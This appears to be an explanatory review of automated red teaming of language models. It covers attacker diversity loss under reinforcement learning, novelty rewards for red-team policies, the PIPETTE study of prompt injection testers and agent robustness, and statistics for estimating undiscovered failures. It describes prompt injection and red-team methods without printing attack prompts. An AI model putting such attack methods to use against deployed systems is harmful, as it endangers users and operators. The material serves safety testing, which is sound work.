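Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it misbehaves. In automated red teaming of language models, a policy called the attacker writes prompts, the model under test (the defender) answers them, and a judge decides whether each attack succeeded.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) investigated where in this loop the attacks become similar. In each of 24 iterations, a 14-billion-parameter attacker made 16 attempts to elicit each of 96 unwanted behaviours, then trained on the results with GRPO. Successful attacks received a reward of 1 and all others received 0, with no reward for novelty.

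Tava ran three versions of the experiment. In the co-trained version, the defender also trained after every second iteration, learning to refuse attacks that had succeeded. In the second version, the defender stayed frozen. The third was the co-trained version with the attacker's learning rate halved.

To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 held-out behaviours and averaged the embedding distance between attacks on the same behaviour. Diversity retention is this average divided by the untrained attacker's average, so a value of 1 means no loss.

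| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retention, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

At iteration 12, the attacker facing a frozen defender succeeded at least once in eight attempts on every held-out behaviour, but it had lost half its diversity. By iteration 24, all three attackers had this perfect success rate and were less diverse than before training. A team that tracked only this success rate would have missed the loss of diversity.

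The gap between the co-trained and frozen versions at iteration 12 suggests that an adapting defender keeps attacks varied, but the gap had nearly closed by iteration 24. The early gap is also uncertain because each version ran with only one seed. The two versions had identical settings until the defender's first update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) had earlier co-trained an attacker and a defender with three other seeds. Those runs had retention of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12, so the new run's 0.891 is the highest of the four. Using the average of all four instead would reduce the gap from 0.40 to 0.27.

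The evidence that attacks narrow at all is stronger. In the three earlier runs, retention ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while first-attempt success rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

Halving the learning rate seems to have preserved diversity at iteration 12 mainly because the attacker had learned so little. In iterations where 50–60% of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.87 for the co-trained attacker, 0.71 at half the learning rate and 0.64 with the frozen defender. Each average covers only one to four iterations.

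### Six possible causes

Tava tested six explanations against the records of these runs:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Does it explain the narrowing? |
|---|---|---|
| The defender learns to block most attacks, leaving few that work | The attacker narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen | It isn't necessary |
| Some attacks succeed more often than others | Attacks similar to earlier successes did better in every run | Probably in part |
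| Training reinforces whatever succeeds | Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general | Probably in part, but not tested directly |
| The random choice of attacks to train on is unrepresentative | The chosen attacks were as varied as the rest | No |
| A few very large updates | The half-rate attacker had only small updates and still lost 30% of its diversity | Not as the main cause |
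| The measure reacts to longer attacks | Adjusting for length recovers between a tenth and a half of the loss | In part |

Large updates may still have made the narrowing begin earlier. The frozen version had the largest updates, in its first two iterations, and it also narrowed first. The defender trained for only about 12 optimiser steps per update, so a defender that learned faster might have a different effect.

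Over iterations 2 to 12, Tava matched each attack with the most similar one from the previous iteration. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed. This difference appeared in all three versions and was no smaller just after a defender update. It could come from a weakness in the defender, a quirk of the judge or the content of the attacks, but the records aren't enough to tell which.

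Late in the co-trained run, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words. Between iterations 19 and 24, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Using that opening more often therefore raises the average reward, unlike in the earlier three-output example, where the solutions tied for the highest reward. Attacks would become somewhat less varied even without a feedback loop that amplifies an early lead.

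The evidence for reinforcement is less direct. In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general at all 72 updates. This means the reward selects a narrower set, but it doesn't show that the update then makes those attacks more likely, because Tava didn't measure the probability of the same attacks before and after an update.

Another way to test whether reinforcement drives the narrowing is to group attacks into broad families. If it does, families that are over-represented among successful attacks should grow in the next iteration. The correlation between over-representation and growth was close to zero in the earlier runs (between −0.01 and 0.15) and stronger in the new ones (0.30 to 0.65). Tava concludes that the narrowing arises somewhere between the judge's score and the next batch of attacks, and doesn't claim a single cause.

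Other measures of diversity would have given different results. The overlap in three-word sequences between attacks on the same behaviour hardly changed in any version, so a measure of wording would have shown no loss. In one earlier run, the mix of families became more balanced while the attacks within each family grew more alike. All the embedding distances come from one model, and Tava recommends repeating the measurement with another.

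### Ways of asking for variety

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) reward an attacker for success and for novelty. They measure novelty by comparing each new prompt with every prompt from earlier in training, using both overlapping word sequences and embeddings. They also add an entropy bonus, but argue that randomness alone isn't enough, because a random policy can keep returning to a few prompts it has already found.

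In the first experiment, a small language model, the attacker, learned to extend film reviews so that another small model would continue them with toxic text. Over three seeds, the curiosity-driven attacker found about as many effective prompts as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were much more diverse. Against models trained to follow instructions, it also found a larger number of effective prompts.

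Hong and colleagues describe the result as greater coverage. However, their diversity scores use word overlap and embedding distance, the same two features they rewarded. The scores also pool all the prompts written during training. Pooling is reasonable for a tester that keeps everything it finds, but it doesn't show whether the final policy still writes varied prompts.

*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on the history of prompts encourage diversity at first but weaken as training continues. One possible reason is that repeating a recent prompt has little effect on the average similarity to the whole history. After 10,000 prompts, an exact copy of the latest one changes that average by at most about 0.0001.

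*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separates the choice of goal from the attack. A language model first generates a long list of goals, each with its own test of success, and the attacker trains on all of them. The resulting attacks were diverse by the usual measures, but Beutel and colleagues noticed that the attacker often used a small set of tactics for every goal.

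One method trains the tester by letting it make several attempts at each goal while seeing its earlier ones. Each attempt earns a reward for succeeding and for differing from earlier attempts in style or tactics. This reportedly produced considerably more diverse attacks than previous methods, with high success rates. The list of goals still limits what the tester can find, since it earns no reward for finding a kind of harm that nobody listed.

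*RedTopic* (2025) rewards topic diversity and reports more of it than earlier methods achieved, along with high success rates. But an attacker could cover every topic with a single strategy, so evaluations need to measure topic and strategy diversity separately.

Other testers use methods from earlier sections. Rainbow Teaming, by Samvelyan and colleagues, keeps a MAP-Elites archive of attacks, with a cell for each combination of risk and style. People have to choose the risk and style categories in advance, and *DiveR-CT* objects that the archive also needs human-written examples to start from.

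Seanie Lee and colleagues train an attacker as a GFlowNet, which aims to generate each attack with probability proportional to its reward. They then fine-tune a model on the successful attacks the GFlowNet collected. *DiveR-CT* points out that matching probabilities to rewards gives the attacker no incentive to search for new kinds of attack.

The research organisation Transluce addresses this by training a series of investigator agents. Training penalises each new investigator for using strategies that earlier ones already use, so repeating a known success earns less reward than finding a new one. The advantage over giving a single policy a novelty bonus is that the earlier investigators remain available, so a later one can abandon their strategies without those strategies being lost.

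The coverage results for these methods aren't comparable, because the methods differ in their targets, judges and definitions of a distinct attack. A fair comparison would require running them all against the same target with the same budget, then counting strategies by a rule that none of them had been trained on.

### When rewording counts as variety

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether finding more attacks helps developers build a safer model. It studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a language-model agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It used two existing testers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect successful attacks, trained agents to resist those attacks, and then tested the agents on attacks they had not seen.

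PISmith attacked one small model, Qwen3-4B, much more successfully than RL-Hammer did. It succeeded at least once on 69% of the 560 training tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The table gives the highest success rate that any of three unseen attack methods achieved against the agents after training. The last column is for a new tester that He and colleagues designed.

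| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer attacks | Trained on PISmith attacks | Trained on PIPETTE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Agents trained on PISmith's attacks were less robust than those trained on RL-Hammer's in three of the four settings. This evidence is limited because the evaluation had only 40 tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 points, and in two of the settings the results differed by a single task. Still, the table shows that training against a stronger attacker did not reliably produce a safer agent.

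He et al. attribute this to repeated strategies. PISmith includes an entropy bonus. The RL-Hammer paper tests rewards for differences in word sequences and embeddings, and finds that the policy could earn them by rewording its attacks and adding unrelated text, without changing the underlying strategy. Training an agent on thousands of such attacks may fix only one weakness.

*PIPETTE* instead rewards new strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and an algorithm reduces these descriptions to a dictionary of recurring components. Another model rates how well the dictionary explains a new attack, from 0 to 1. Only successful attacks earn a bonus, which is 1 minus this rating. If the dictionary explains 90% of a reworded attack, the bonus is 0.1. The tester regularly adds new strategies to the dictionary and keeps the old ones, so the policy can't regain the bonus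 by returning to an old strategy.

He and colleagues also estimated coverage by measuring how well each tester's dictionary explained attacks from a separate method. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after its first two rounds, even as it kept finding more successful attacks.

These ratings depend on the same kind of model judgement that the policy trained on, so the robustness results are better evidence. PIPETTE's attacks produced the most robust agents in all four settings. Its attacks also outnumbered PISmith's by 16–18%, so quantity may account for a small part of the improvement. PIPETTE succeeded on slightly more of the training tasks than PISmith for Qwen3-4B and considerably more for Llama-8B, so the new reward didn't make the tester less effective.

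### Estimating what a tester missed

The most direct way to check a learned tester is to hide some known failures from it and count how many it finds. These might be faults from earlier versions, failures that people have reported or faults that engineers planted. If the tester finds all 50 failures in a random sample, one can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 6% of failures like these. Known failures are rarely a random sample, though, because people discover the easy ones first.

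In simulation, random sampling can provide an unbiased set of failures, but it takes a great deal of computation. Delecki and colleagues needed 2 billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, to collect 1,000 failures of the lunar lander. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a later study of a car crossing a junction, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) ran 707 million simulations of one scenario and found 1,028 collisions.

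Even 1,000 known failures provide little evidence about rare kinds of failure. A kind that makes up 0.1% of all failures would contribute about one example, so a tester could miss that kind completely and still have 99.9% measured coverage.

Random simulation is also informative when it finds no failures. If a million random runs produce none, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. An unsuccessful search by a trained policy gives no such bound, because the policy doesn't sample disturbances at their natural rates. Lee and colleagues note that formal verification can prove that a mathematical model of a system has no failures of a given type, but it's hard to apply to large systems.

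When no list of known failures exists, comparing the results of two independent testers gives an estimate of how many failures both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose one tester finds 40 kinds of failure, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second tester found half of the first one's failures, so its 30 are probably about half of the total, which would be 60. Together the testers found 50, which leaves about 10 undiscovered.

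The estimate is far too low if both testers find the same easy failures. Suppose there are 100 kinds of failure, of which both testers always find 25, and each tester has a 10% chance of finding any of the other 75. On average, each finds 32.5 and they share 25.75, which gives an estimated total of 41. Together they have found about 39, so they appear to have missed about 2, when they have missed about 61. Two testers built from the same language model could easily have this problem. A person, a random sampler and a trained policy are less likely to miss the same failures.

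The chance that the next failure a tester finds will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. If 1,000 failures include three kinds that appeared only once, this chance is about 0.3%. The samples should be independent and come from a tester that is no longer training, since each training update changes the tester's probabilities. The rule for counting kinds has to ignore wording, or nearly every attack will seem new and the estimate will never fall.

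This estimate describes only what the same tester would find next. With the original reward, all 25 failures that Corso and colleagues found were of one kind, so the estimated chance of finding another kind is zero. Changing the reward revealed two more kinds in the same simulator. A tester that stops finding new kinds of failure may have found them all or may have collapsed, and running a differently designed tester on the same system can help show which.
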